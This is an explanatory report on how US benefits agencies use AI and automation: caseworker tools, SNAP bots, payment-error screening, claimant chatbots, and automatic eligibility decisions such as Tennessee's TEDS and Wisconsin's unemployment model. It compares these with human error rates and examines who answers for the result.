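# Handing a public benefits agency to AI, or using AI to assist its staff

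## What a benefits agency does and what can be handed over

A public benefits agency is a government body that decides who qualifies for help such as health coverage, food assistance or an income after a job loss, and then pays for it. In the United States, states run most of these agencies under federal rules and largely with federal money. Caseworkers, whom unemployment agencies call adjudicators, gather the facts on a claim and decide it. An agency can use artificial intelligence (AI) to help a caseworker with a task, or it can let AI make the decisions and, in the extreme case, run the service. How well either approach works varies from one part of the agency to another.

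Most of the evidence comes from four US programmes. Medicaid is joint federal and state health coverage for people with low incomes. CHIP, a companion programme, covers children whose families earn somewhat too much for Medicaid. Medicare is federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, and private insurers run a large part of it. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (formerly food stamps), gives low-income households money for groceries. Unemployment insurance temporarily pays workers who lose a job through no fault of their own.

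### One claim, from application to appeal

A woman who works irregular hours in a warehouse might apply to her state's Medicaid agency for herself and her seven-year-old son. The application asks who lives with her and what they earn. Errors can start here. If the form asks for "monthly income" and her hours change every week, she may give a figure that is true of only one month. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS, 2024) lists application design and good electronic data sources among the things that make processing timely and accurate.

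The agency next gathers evidence by comparing her answers with wage records and other databases. If they match, she may not need to send anything. If they don't, perhaps because the wage record is a few months old, the agency asks for pay slips and sets a deadline.

The agency then makes the eligibility determination, the formal decision on whether a person qualifies. Much of it is arithmetic, but someone has to settle who counts as part of the household and which money counts as income. Children qualify at higher family incomes than adults do, so the son may get coverage and the mother may not. Federal rules give the state 45 days to decide a claim that is not based on disability. According to CMS's *May 2026* (2026) snapshot of the programme, states decided 72% of income-based applications within seven days and took more than 45 days to decide 5%. Part of that speed already comes from software,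 as CMS notes that processing times depend partly on how far a state has automated its eligibility system.

The agency sends a notice that gives the result, the reason and how to appeal. Without a clear notice, the mother cannot tell what to dispute. A refusal is one kind of adverse decision, which is any decision to deny, cut or end a benefit or to demand money back. If the agency approves the claim, it pays her doctors, or pays a private insurer that does. Some treatments then need prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve them before she receives them. That decision is about care and requires medical evidence that the eligibility file does not contain.

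Agencies also decide whether to renew people's coverage. In May 2026, 5.7 million people in Medicaid and CHIP were due for renewal. States renewed 48% of them using data they could already obtain and another 20% from a returned form. They ended coverage for 19%, and most of those people, 15% of everyone due, lost it for procedural reasons such as a missing form. Nobody can tell from these counts how many of them still qualified. The share renewed from existing data ranged from 7% to 82% across states, even though the same federal rules apply to all of them.

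Alongside all of this, the agency checks for fraud by matching its rolls against other records to find people who have died, moved or failed to report wages. A match is a reason to ask questions, and the agency makes mistakes when it treats one as proof. The mother's last resort is an appeal, where a hearing officer reviews the case afresh.

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how claims in other programmes follow the same course, with some awkward extra steps. SNAP applicants must have an interview, which is often available only during working hours. In unemployment insurance, the former employer may oppose the claim by saying that the worker quit or deserved dismissal, and the adjudicator has to question both sides, sometimes for weeks. A tool that can handle the warehouse worker's wage records might be of little use in deciding why she left her job.

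### The work that no single claim shows

Managers also have to work out what a new statute means, often with little guidance. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026), published by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposes the law, describes a current example. In July 2025 Congress cut SNAP and required most states to pay 5% to 15% of benefit costs from October 2027, depending on how often they pay the wrong amount. States had to carry out the cuts while waiting for needed details from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP. A 43-day federal shutdown disrupted the programme in the meantime. States are now preparing budgets for fiscal year 2028 without knowing when or how they must pay their share, which their legislatures will have to fund.

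The same law forces states to weigh accuracy against access. The payment error rate counts benefits paid in the wrong amount but leaves out eligible households that a state turns away. A state that denied every application would have a payment error rate of zero, as the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) points out. States have responded to the new penalty with measures such as shorter approval periods and heavier demands for proof. How much access to give up for accuracy is a policy question that skill at processing claims does not settle. This matters for delegation because software built to minimise payment errors would be subject to the same bad incentive unless officials also penalised wrongful denials.

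Emergencies are the other large part of an agency's work. Ho and colleagues report that early in the pandemic, new claims for regular unemployment benefits were 11 to 33 times their level in the preceding three months, while Congress added three more programmes for the same agencies to run. Under the federal funding formula, Minnesota's agency would have needed about 4,000 staff, but it had about 1,500. Agencies borrowed people from other departments, hired contractors to answer telephones, and had to decide which work could wait.

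### Three arrangements for the same claim

An assistive tool is AI that prepares, suggests or checks something for an official, who makes the decision. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built one for Colorado's unemployment agency. It proposes topics that need follow-up and drafts questions for the worker or the employer, and the adjudicator edits or discards them. An automated decision is one that takes effect without an official considering the individual case. Under full delegation, AI runs a public function from application to payment and appeal, and officials see only totals or exceptions. Full delegation is still mostly at the planning stage. The United Arab Emirates has announced a plan for AI-run services.

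Applied to the warehouse worker's claim, the three look like this:

| Stage | Assistive tool | Automated decision | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application and evidence | Software points out that her form and the wage record disagree; the caseworker decides what to ask | Software requests pay slips whenever the two differ by more than a set amount | AI chooses what to ask, and whom, and when it has enough |
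| Determination | Software suggests a result; the caseworker decides | Software applies the income limit and the result takes effect | AI decides, including where the rules are unclear |
| Notice and payment | Software drafts the letter; the caseworker corrects and sends it | Software sends a standard letter and opens coverage | AI writes the letter, starts payment and handles her questions |
| Renewal and fraud checks | Software lists cases that deserve a look | Software renews or closes the case | AI decides whom to check and what follows |
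| Appeal | Software summarises the file for the hearing officer | A hearing officer decides | AI decides; officials see totals or exceptions |

Three things vary separately in practice: who does the work, who has authority to decide, and who answers for the result. The table's columns, read from left to right, therefore do not form a single scale from less AI to more.

Suppose software reads every document in the mother's file, calculates her income and drafts a denial, and a caseworker signs it after two minutes. The software has done nearly all the work, but the caseworker keeps formal authority over the decision. How real that authority is depends on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. Now suppose one line of code closes any case whose renewal form is ten days late. The work is trivial, yet it determines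 whether she has health coverage. An agency that wants to keep control therefore has to look at which steps take effect without a person's approval, because limiting how much work it gives to software isn't enough. US law already reserves some benefits decisions for merit staff, the public employees protected by civil service rules.

Answering for a result means explaining it, correcting it and bearing its cost. That duty can fall on the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system or the vendor that built it (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026, *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*). A state could hand over all the work and most of the authority to AI and still accept full liability. It could also have a caseworker sign every denial even though nobody at the agency can explain the calculation. There is an accountability gap when a decision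 harms the mother and she cannot make any person or body explain it, correct it and bear the cost.

### Four kinds of system

Any of these arrangements can use quite different technologies, all of which are called "AI". A rules engine is software that applies eligibility rules people have written as explicit conditions. A statistical model learns a pattern from past cases and typically produces a score, such as the likelihood that a claim is fraudulent. A language model, trained on a vast body of text, reads and writes prose and can be used for many tasks. An AI agent works toward a goal over many steps and operates other software without a prompt for each step. Rystrøm and colleagues use five classes instead of these four because they separate statistical models whose logic an expert can inspect from those whose logic nobody can.

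Rules engines, statistical models and language models fail in different ways. If a programmer misreads the income rule, a rules engine will repeat the mistake for every family in the same position, but an auditor who reads the code can find it. Correct code can also do harm. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that refuses anyone out of work for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave. A statistical model can reproduce inequalities in the records it was trained on, and if its logic is hard to inspect, an auditor has to test it by running cases through it and checking the results. A language model can also give a fluent reason for a denial that does not reflect what produced the denial, and the agency usually depends on an outside company for the model.

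A caseworker can read a letter drafted by AI before it goes out, but an AI agent can query three databases, write to an employer and suspend a payment before anyone reviews its work. The agency must therefore set limits on the agent beforehand and monitor it as it works.

So evidence about one type of system is weak evidence about another. An experiment that shows caseworkers trusting a risk score too much does not establish how they treat a well-argued paragraph, which may persuade them more. Even the word "chatbot" has meant a scripted menu in one decade and a language model in the next. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 of the most-cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. They could not tell which type of system 55% of the papers studied, and 41% drew at least one conclusion broader than the system studied could support. None studied agents, partly because a sample picked by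 citations misses recent work, but this still means that the established literature contains very little evidence on full delegation.

### How well human-run agencies perform

AI has to be judged against existing agencies, whose record is poor in places. The most often quoted figure comes from USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*, which reports that states made at least one error in 44.5% of SNAP denials, terminations and suspensions in fiscal year 2023, up from 23% in 2016. Errors include wrong decisions, inaccurate or unclear notices, procedures that staff did not follow, and actions or letters that came at the wrong time. The rate therefore includes households that were correctly denied but got an unclear letter.

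The decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) reports an overall rate of 43.8% for fiscal year 2024, with 7% in South Dakota and 82% in Georgia.

Magesh and colleagues write that 44% of denials are incorrect, and FRAC treats the whole rate as wrongful denials, but the official definition supports neither reading. FRAC is right, however, that the rate misses some failures. If an applicant cannot get through to a caseworker for the compulsory interview, the state records a proper denial for a missed interview. For software that only makes the decision, 17% is the fairer comparison, though it probably understates human error. For a system that also runs the procedure and writes the letters, the fairer comparison is about 44%.

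Households that do receive SNAP often get the wrong amount. USDA (2026) reports a payment error rate of 10.62% for fiscal year 2025. Bergh and Rosenbaum break this down into 9.28% of benefit dollars overpaid and 1.33% underpaid, and attribute most errors to honest mistakes by applicants, eligibility workers and computer programmers. Programmers contribute to these errors because human-run agencies have long relied on software.

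Delay is the best-documented failure in unemployment insurance. The U.S. Department of Labor expects states to make at least 87% of first payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on the state. Before the pandemic, states made about 90% on time. Magesh and colleagues report a low of 52%, and Ho and colleagues report that the rate did not pass 80% again until 2023. Accuracy also fell, with the share of decisions that passed a federal quality review dropping from over 80% to below 60%. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated fraudulent payments at $100 billion to $135 billion.

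Hiring did not fix this quickly. New adjudicators typically train for six to eight weeks, and when California took on extra staff, some tasks took two to five times longer because experienced workers had to stop to train them. Capacity that an agency could add within days would have helped a great deal in 2020, but the fraud losses show the risk of adding it without checks.

The 52% low came during a once-in-a-generation surge, so a system that beat it would not have shown much. Ordinary years are a harder test, though sometimes only slightly. From 2010 to 2019, states met the federal standard for decision quality only 52% of the time. The consequences of missing it were mild. The Labor Department can require a corrective plan, and states filed 874 in 2022. It can also withdraw all administrative funding, but it appears never to have done so. The North Carolina State Auditor found that 31,366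 of 111,413 first payments missed the 14-day standard, which the state has not met since 2011. Massachusetts made just 49% of first payments within 35 days in October 2025, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Despite improvement, Mass. unemployment system remains one of the worst* (2026), but nearly 74% by December.

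## AI tools that help caseworkers and claimants

Unemployment adjudicators spend much of their time writing questions to workers and their former employers, and a vague question can lead to another round of letters. Magesh and colleagues chose this task for their Colorado tool after watching adjudicators do it. Many adjudicators kept their own questions in a spreadsheet, copied one into the case system and changed the details to fit the claim. Less experienced staff found good questions hard to write.

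### How the Colorado tool works

The tool uses two language models to help an adjudicator write questions to workers and employers. The adjudicator opens a claim, reads the worker's application and the employer's reply, and decides whether to write to either of them. The first model lists points that may need follow-up, such as an accusation that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator selects the topics she wants and can add an instruction, for example a limit on the number of questions. The second model then drafts questions from her choices, each in its own text box, and she rewrites, deletes or adds to them before the questionnaire is final. The tool gives no opinion on whether the worker should get benefits.

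Both models are versions of Llama 3 8B, a small model that Meta released for anyone to download. Colorado required claimants' data to stay on systems it controlled, which ruled out the stronger models that companies run on their own servers. The researchers trained both models further on questions that adjudicators had written, using only claims handled by staff whom managers considered among the most experienced, so the tool imitates some of the agency's best staff. It is also much weaker than the models available in late 2026, so its results don't show the most that a tool of this kind could do.

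### What the trial found

Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims, all from people who had quit their jobs. Each adjudicator used the tool one week and worked without it the next. Every claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, and the trial produced 788 draft questionnaires. Six reviewers from the agency's quality team and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim and chose the better one to send, without knowing who or what had written each. Some pairs included the questionnaire the agency had originally sent, or a draft from the model that no human had edited.

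The tool saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which is indistinguishable from nothing. Adjudicators got through some easy claims faster, but on harder ones they spent the time they had saved on editing. Questionnaires grew slightly, from 3.8 questions to 4.3. The reviewers' choices were as follows:

| Questionnaires compared | Comparisons | Reviewers' preference |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with tool, adjudicator without | 750 | No clear preference |
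| Adjudicator with tool, model alone | 202 | Strongly for the adjudicator with the tool |
| Model alone, questionnaire sent at the time | 90 | Model 54%, historical 31%, equal 14% |
| Adjudicator without tool, questionnaire sent at the time | 105 | Trial adjudicator 56%, historical 26% |

All eight adjudicators nevertheless called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes. Half thought it saved them time. An agency that relied on a staff survey would probably have bought the tool.

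Two of the eight said that the tool often led them to topics they might have missed. They asked 1.1 more questions on average when they used it, and reviewers strongly preferred their assisted drafts. Their questionnaires were clearly weaker than their colleagues' without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. Magesh and colleagues suggest that such a tool could make a claimant's treatment depend less on which adjudicator gets the file. That would be valuable, but the finding comes from only two people, whom the researchers grouped together based on those two people's survey answers.

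The model's lead over the historical questionnaires is also uncertain. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Magesh and colleagues describe the model as significantly better, a stronger claim than 90 comparisons can support.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why a model that seems to beat the agency's past work failed to improve the work of its adjudicators. First, the agency chose the participants, who may have been better than its average adjudicator. Second, the participants worked without a backlog and saw the relevant facts on one screen. Third, they may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). All three explanations fit the last row of the table, which shows that participants without AI easily beat the historical questionnaires.

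The explanations have different practical consequences. If the participants were unusually skilled, the tool should help ordinary or new staff more than it helped them. If time pressure caused the poor historical work, the tool should help most in a backlog. But if the single screen made the difference, the agency could get much of the gain by displaying its files better, without buying AI.

In Colorado, adjudicators working with AI did better than the AI alone but no better than adjudicators working without it, although people often assume the combination will outperform both. Magesh and colleagues cite earlier studies in other fields where the person or the machine alone did better than the two together. The Colorado adjudicators did improve the AI's draft questions, sending only 22% unchanged and discarding about 1%. These figures show little sign of automation bias, but a clumsy question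 is easier to spot than a wrong decision.

The tool's value therefore depends on what the agency would use without it. Experienced staff with time to think seem to gain little from it. In a surge like that of 2020, when new hires face a long queue, the realistic alternative is closer to the historical questionnaires, and even the model's unedited questions might be better than those. The trial did not test those conditions. It also measured only the quality of the questions, so it cannot show whether better questions led to fewer rounds of letters, faster payment or more accurate decisions.

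### Software bots that do the typing

Much of a caseworker's day involves no judgement. Robotic process automation is software that follows fixed rules to click and type through an agency's existing system, as a clerk would. These "bots" are closer to a rules engine than to a language model, but they have been in use for longer and provide better evidence of what happens when busy staff have to finish work that software started. Nine states were using them in SNAP by January 2022. *Analysis of Robotic Process Automation in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (Wroblewska, Kessler and colleagues, 2023), a federal study, examined three of those states.

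Connecticut's bot, launched in February 2021, picks up a renewal form a household has filed online. It checks whether anything has changed, copies the answers into the eligibility system and compares them with other records. It then creates a task for an eligibility worker and notes what it did and what still needs attention. The worker reviews the case and makes the decision, as SNAP rules require.

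Renewals that the bot fully processed took an average of 10.5 days to reach a decision, compared with 8.9 days for those it partly processed and 3.8 days for those that workers handled without it. The bot usually finished its part about two and a half days after the form arrived, so most of the delay came afterwards, while the case waited for a worker. These figures do not prove that the bot slowed renewals, because Connecticut could not supply data from before the launch and the cases that went to the bot may have differed from the rest.

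Wroblewska and colleagues think that workers may have been repeating the bot's checks. The agency offered only emails and a guide as extra training at launch, and some workers mistook the bot for a colleague who was leaving cases unfinished. Checking is sensible when nobody has explained what the software does, but it uses up the time the software was supposed to save. Workers in a pilot had expected to save about nine minutes per case. The bot cost roughly $1.1 million by the end of its first year, and by the study's estimate it would not pay for itself within ten years. To break even, it would have had to process ten times as many cases or save 1.6 hours on each, which is longer than a case takes. The estimate leaves out any benefit from fewer errors.

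Georgia's bot did a similar job for a similar price and did not speed up decisions either. But its cases had a lower payment error rate, and when the researchers counted that benefit, the bot paid for itself within a year. Some of the difference in error rates may come from the type of case, because the bot handled only renewals that needed no interview and the researchers compared them with a sample of all cases.

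New Mexico used a bot for a simpler task, updating clients' addresses. Clients had sometimes waited more than two hours to speak to an eligibility worker about this. With the bot, they spent about ten minutes in a web chat, and the new address was in the system about four minutes later.

Some bots do more than prepare a case. A February 2025 memo from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service describes a Texas bot that compares SNAP records with death records. If it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, it updates the case, which triggers a notice of adverse action. A person wrongly listed as dead would then have to answer the notice to keep the benefit. The bot's technology is no more advanced than Connecticut's, but it comes much closer to an automated decision.

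### Finding payment errors before the money goes out

Congress's penalty for SNAP payment errors has given states a strong reason to buy software that checks caseworkers' decisions. Michigan's tool, MiCARA, flags possible mistakes in a case before approval. It combines fixed rules with AI, and the state told States Newsroom that it runs on Google's Vertex AI platform (*Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). An eligibility specialist reviews the flags and remains responsible for the decision. The department wants the software to scan every case because staff can check only a small number by hand.

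Its results so far are hard to interpret. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors. That is roughly $9 per review, and the flagged errors may not be real. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case, so nobody outside the department can tell how much work it creates for staff or how many families have to explain information that was correct.

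Nevada bought a different product from the software company SAS for about $1 million. It scores the state's benefit decisions each month by how likely they are to be wrong and how much money is at stake, and caseworkers start with the highest scores (SAS, 2026). SAS reports that caseworkers identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments after the first two months. Nevada has said that the system has caused no wrongful denials or delays. The company's figure covers only overpayments, although underpayments also count towards the error rate.

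States are buying these tools before anyone has good evidence that they work because the tools cost little compared with the penalties they might prevent. Nevada faces a possible penalty of $52 million if its error rate stays above 6%. A $1 million tool would be worth its cost if it raised the state's chance of avoiding that penalty by two percentage points. West Virginia has spent nearly $900,000 on the same product and expects to have it fully working by early 2027. Florida set aside $4 million for its own system. Democratic lawmakers have questioned Florida's plan (WLRN, *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI*, 2026), and Blake quotes a letter in which seven members of Congress call the technology "relatively unproven".

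If the software flags a weekly wage that a caseworker entered as a monthly one, the caseworker can fix it from the file and the family avoids a demand for repayment months later. But the caseworker may instead ask the family for more proof and hold the case until it arrives. A family that misses the deadline loses its benefit, and if it was eligible all along, the payment error rate does not include the mistake. ACLU of Michigan's *ACLU Raises Concerns, Wants Answers About Michigan's Use of AI* raises this concern about eligible applicants. According to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026), the group also wants to know whether the tool makes more mistakes on complicated applications or those from people whose first language is not English.

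Michigan's chief operating officer for health and human services told state senators that the tool would target cases likely to contain payment errors, and then that it would target those "most likely for fraud". CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* explains that the two differ because most payment errors are honest mistakes. A caseworker will probably treat an applicant differently if they read a flag as a sign of dishonesty rather than as a possible typing error.

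Stricter checking can push eligible people out even without AI. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump's One Big Beautiful Bill has cut food assistance for millions* reports that Arizona tightened its vetting while short of staff. The number of people on SNAP there fell by half, or nearly 500,000. One mother of four needed eight months to get her benefits back. Nobody knows how many of those who lost benefits still qualified, and some of the fall comes from new eligibility rules. Still, a tool that flags more cases for an understaffed office to check could easily make things worse, even if most of its flags were right.

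Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that the most important issue is who bears the cost of a false alarm. The state bears it if benefits continue while a caseworker looks into a flag, and the household bears it if they stop. Dedyaev also argues that systems meant to support people tend to drift towards controlling them, because an agency can count the money it recovers far more easily than the hardship it prevents. Six case studies cannot establish how common this drift is, but the figures from Michigan and Nevada fit the argument, since both are sums of money found.

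### Chatbots and phone agents

Claimants also deal with AI directly. States adopted chatbots quickly during the pandemic, when callers in Florida and Wyoming reported waits of eight hours or more. Ho and colleagues found chatbots for unemployment insurance in 25 states and asked each one three questions. Only 14 gave a useful answer to "How do I file for unemployment insurance?" Eight could say which documents a claimant needs, and six properly addressed whether someone who quit for health reasons can qualify. New York's chatbot, which had won an award, could not answer any of the three questions. Georgia had advertised that its chatbot identified requests correctly 99% of the time, but the chatbot failed the question about documents.

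Most of these were scripted menus with some ability to match typed words to stored answers. Five states appeared to use language models, which did much better on the same questions. Ho and colleagues then gave those five a harder test of eleven questions. Indiana's and Mississippi's each got ten right, Florida's nine, Michigan's seven and South Dakota's three. None accepted the false claim that anyone unhappy at work can quit and collect benefits.

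The chatbots' mistakes were mostly about numbers and dates. Florida's chatbot correctly stated that a claimant needs total earnings of 1.5 times the highest quarter. It then said that $7,000 was too little for someone whose highest quarter was $3,000, when the threshold would be $4,500. Mississippi's chatbot gave the right amount, $780, but applied it to a full year of earnings instead of the highest quarter. The audit dates from July 2025, and current models are much less likely to get the arithmetic wrong. Avoiding the Mississippi error depends instead on whether the system has access to the state's exact rule and uses it.

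There is little good evidence on whether chatbots help people get benefits. Ho and colleagues cite a British experiment in which people using a chatbot took slightly longer to find information but felt that the task was easier. Satisfaction was also a poor measure of performance among Colorado's adjudicators.

The Social Security Administration, which pays retirement and disability benefits to some 74 million Americans, put an AI agent on its telephone line in 2025. KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* describes a former employee who called to ask how his son could avoid an overpayment. The bot kept giving stock answers to other questions until it malfunctioned and put him through to a person. Officials from the previous administration said they had tested a similar bot but held it back until they could clean up the policy information behind it. The agency said in July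 that the bot was handling nearly 41% of calls. That figure does not show how many callers got what they needed, and it may include callers who gave up.

Kern Family Health Care, a California health plan, insures people on Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme. Its AI phone agent, "Angelica", calls members when their coverage is due for renewal. The agent speaks more than 30 languages, explains what the member has to do and books an appointment. The plan's staff then help with the form, and county officials decide whether the person still qualifies. According to KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns*, the agent has made more than 800,000 calls to the plan's 387,000 members since late 2025. The software has cost about $370,000, or less than 50 cents a call, and the plan estimates that having people make the calls would have cost $2.4 million.

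Kern's renewal rate in April was 94.9%, which is high. It is impossible to say how much the calls contributed, because the plan had no comparison group and its members also got help from staff, including county workers stationed in its building. The calls do address a real problem, since many people lose Medicaid over a missing form. The financial incentive is also the opposite of SNAP's, because Medi-Cal pays the plan for its members and the plan loses money when an eligible person drops out. This gives the plan a strong reason to help people renew, but an economist who studies Medicaid pointed out a long-standing fear that insurers could use such software to favour the patients they most want to keep.

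### When advice decides a claim

Suppose the warehouse worker asks a chatbot whether her family can get Medicaid, and it answers that her income is too high. That may be true for her, but her son could still qualify because the income limits for children are higher. If she believes the answer and never applies, he goes without coverage, just as he would if a caseworker had refused him. But the family won't get the notice, reason and right to appeal that come with a refusal, and they won't appear in any count of wrongful denials.

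General information carries less of this risk than advice about one person's case. Ho and colleagues note that civil servants have traditionally given personal advice, but that chatbots blur the line between it and general information. Language models make the problem harder because people are more likely to rely on an answer that seems to fit their own situation than on a page of general questions and answers. If the answer is wrong, they usually have no remedy. US courts rarely hold the government to mistaken advice from its staff, and Ho and colleagues expect courts to treat chatbots the same way.

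An accurate answer can also discourage people from applying. When asked about quitting for health reasons, Colorado's chatbot replied that people who leave without good cause are generally disqualified, and that quitting just to get benefits is fraud and could lead to criminal penalties. A sick worker with a valid claim might well decide not to apply after reading that. When asked about documents, Connecticut's chatbot listed them and told users not to delay filing if some were missing. Someone who follows that advice at least gets a decision from the agency, and can appeal if the decision is wrong.

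## Automatic decisions on who is eligible

In nearly every US state, software can approve a Medicaid application before a caseworker looks at it. Ho and colleagues report that 48 states could decide applications in real time in May 2024, and that 28 of them had a mostly automatic process. The decision normally comes from a rules engine, and language models play little part. Brooks, Tolbert and colleagues (2026) surveyed the states in January 2026 for *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies* and found that 15 used AI in eligibility and enrolment, mainly for supporting tasks such as reading uploaded documents or helping staff look up policy.

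### How a rules engine renews or ends coverage

TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, covers about 1.7 million people. Its eligibility system, TEDS, went live in 2019. The consulting firm Deloitte built the system and still maintains it. *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee in a lawsuit by people who lost coverage, describes how TEDS works.

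When someone's renewal is due, TEDS gathers data from state and federal agencies and applies its rules. The rules cover dozens of categories, such as children, pregnant women and people with disabilities, with different income limits. If the data show that the person qualifies in any category, TEDS renews her coverage and she doesn't have to do anything. If they don't, TennCare sends her a form and may then ask for proof, such as pay slips. If she doesn't reply, or her answers show that she no longer qualifies, the system produces a notice ending her coverage. If-then rules also put together the notice, by adding standard sentences to a template. She has 40 days to appeal, but must do so within 20 to keep her coverage while she waits.

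TEDS improved on TennCare's two previous systems in some ways. It often approves people overnight, whereas the older systems could not decide anything automatically. The workload is also very large. Before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 400,000 applications a year, plus 100,000 renewals and 200,000 checks on reported changes every month.

### What went wrong in Tennessee

Some of the failures began with bad data. When TennCare moved its records into TEDS, it merged DiJuana Davis's family with another family because both had the same case number in the old system. TEDS then sent her letters to the wrong address. She didn't answer because she never received them, and in August 2019 TEDS ended coverage for her and her five children. She found out when she telephoned three days later, and she missed an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare had no way to find other families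 it had sorted wrongly, and relied on them to appeal or apply again.

Other people lost coverage because the system applied the wrong rule. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is a federal cash benefit for people with low incomes who are disabled or elderly, and anyone who receives it can get Medicaid. Some people lose SSI because another Social Security benefit goes up, and federal law lets many of them keep Medicaid anyway. TEDS needed markers showing who used to receive SSI to apply that protection, but it did not load them reliably for months after the launch. Michael Hill belonged in a category for adults disabled since before age 22, which ignores their Social Security income. TEDS put him in a different category that ignores less of it, correctly calculated that his income was too high for that category, and began to end his coverage.

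A third problem was that the rules did not allow for letters that never arrived. Closing a case when nobody replies makes sense if the person received the letter. TennCare refused exceptions and hearings to people who said they had not received it, so the system treated Davis's failure to reply like anyone else's.

Staff did not reliably catch missing markers. Until 2020 they had to search the underlying data for them, and they did not always do so. In May 2023 an employee checked the usual place for a marker, didn't find one, and wrongly warned another disabled man that his coverage would soon end. One fix did address the cause. TennCare now asks the Social Security Administration to confirm that a person's SSI has stopped before relying on that information to deny coverage.

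In August 2024, five years after Davis lost her coverage, the court ruled that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. It found that programming errors and design defects had kept the agency from consistently considering every category, and that its notices were misleading because they told people TennCare had considered them for different kinds of coverage. TennCare had cited 95 pages of regulations to justify its decisions. The plaintiffs lost on several other points. The National Health Law Program's *Case Explainer* (2024), written by lawyers for the plaintiffs, highlights the judge's remark that TennCare "sat on its hands for months" before fixing system-wide errors. The Tennessee Justice Center reports that the court then ordered mediation, with a hearing on remedies if that fails.

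Other states had problems similar to Tennessee's. *Medicaid for Millions in America Hinges on Deloitte-Run Systems Plagued by Errors* (Pradhan and Liss, 2024) draws on state audits, court documents and interviews to describe faulty notices, misdirected mail and systems that froze for hours. This evidence shows how automatic decisions fail, but not whether they fail more often than caseworkers' decisions.

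Automatic closure is the riskiest part of these systems. Brooks and colleagues found that 44 states automatically close a case on or shortly after the renewal date if they have no record of the renewal information, even though the form may have arrived and not yet been opened. To prevent wrongful closures, 38 states now flag papers received by any route, up from 33 in 2025. In the other states, a family's coverage may depend on whether it sent its form online or by post.

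### Wisconsin's model and its backlog

Wisconsin's unemployment agency fell far behind during the pandemic because of old software and a surge in claims, and it used a statistical model trained on its staff's past decisions. StateScoop's *Google’s AI helped Wisconsin clear unemployment backlog* reports that 770,000 claims were waiting when the agency's new head took over in autumn 2020.

When the agency can't confirm that someone qualifies, it places a "hold" on the claim, and payment stops until staff resolve the hold. Google and a subcontractor trained the model to predict whether staff would remove a hold. A senior official later said the AI had learned the state's eligibility rules from four million decided claims. The department told the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau, which examined the tool in 2021, that the training data were 2,945,120 resolved holds involving 717,404 people.

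For each hold, the model made a prediction and gave it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The agency considered removing a hold only if the score was above 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the type of prediction. Each week, staff chose a batch of holds to remove, estimated its error rate and asked management to approve it. The tool could release a claim for payment but could not deny one. Any hold it did not remove stayed in the queue for a person.

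According to TMJ4's *Wisconsin unemployment problems persist despite tech giant support*, the $1.1 million contract and the department both required a staff member to make the final decision. But the auditors found no evidence that anyone had reviewed each person or hold individually. By that account, the decisions were automated, even though managers had approved every batch. Whether federal rules on merit staff allowed this is a separate question.

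The agency announced on 30 December 2020 that it had cleared the backlog. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Department of Workforce Development Clears Wisconsin Unemployment Claims Backlog* explains that all remaining relevant issues more than 21 days old had been "assigned for adjudication", so some people in the "cleared" backlog were still waiting for a decision. The figure of 770,000 makes the task look larger than it was. At the end of November, just before the agency began using the model, the backlog consisted of 98,915 holds affecting 65,348 people. Claimants file every week, so one unresolved hold can delay many claims.

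Still, the tool removed 45,913 holds in about a week in December, and 169,257 by the following June. That was less than 6% of the 3 million holds the agency removed during the fiscal year, so staff and other measures removed most of them.

### Did it make "no mistakes"?

Ho and colleagues quote the same official as saying that the AI "made no mistakes", but note that it is unclear what this means. The agency's own projections contradict this if it means the AI made no errors. The projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8% between December 2020 and June 2021, and was about 23% for the 45,913 holds removed in December.

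These rates are projections, and nobody knows the true ones. The agency calculated them from the confidence scores and a November 2020 test that compared the model's predictions with staff decisions. It counted a prediction as an error if it differed from the staff decision, so if staff had misapplied the law and the model made the same mistake, the prediction counted as correct. Staff decisions were an imperfect standard. In 2019, judges reversed 35% of the decisions that claimants appealed, although people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

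The auditors recommended that the agency monitor the model's accuracy over time, for example by checking a sample of removed holds. The agency replied that conditions had not changed, that a small sample would be less informative than its original test, and that manual checks would delay payments. The last objection is weak, because staff could have paid people first and checked a few hundred random cases afterwards. This would also have provided the first direct measurement of the error rate.

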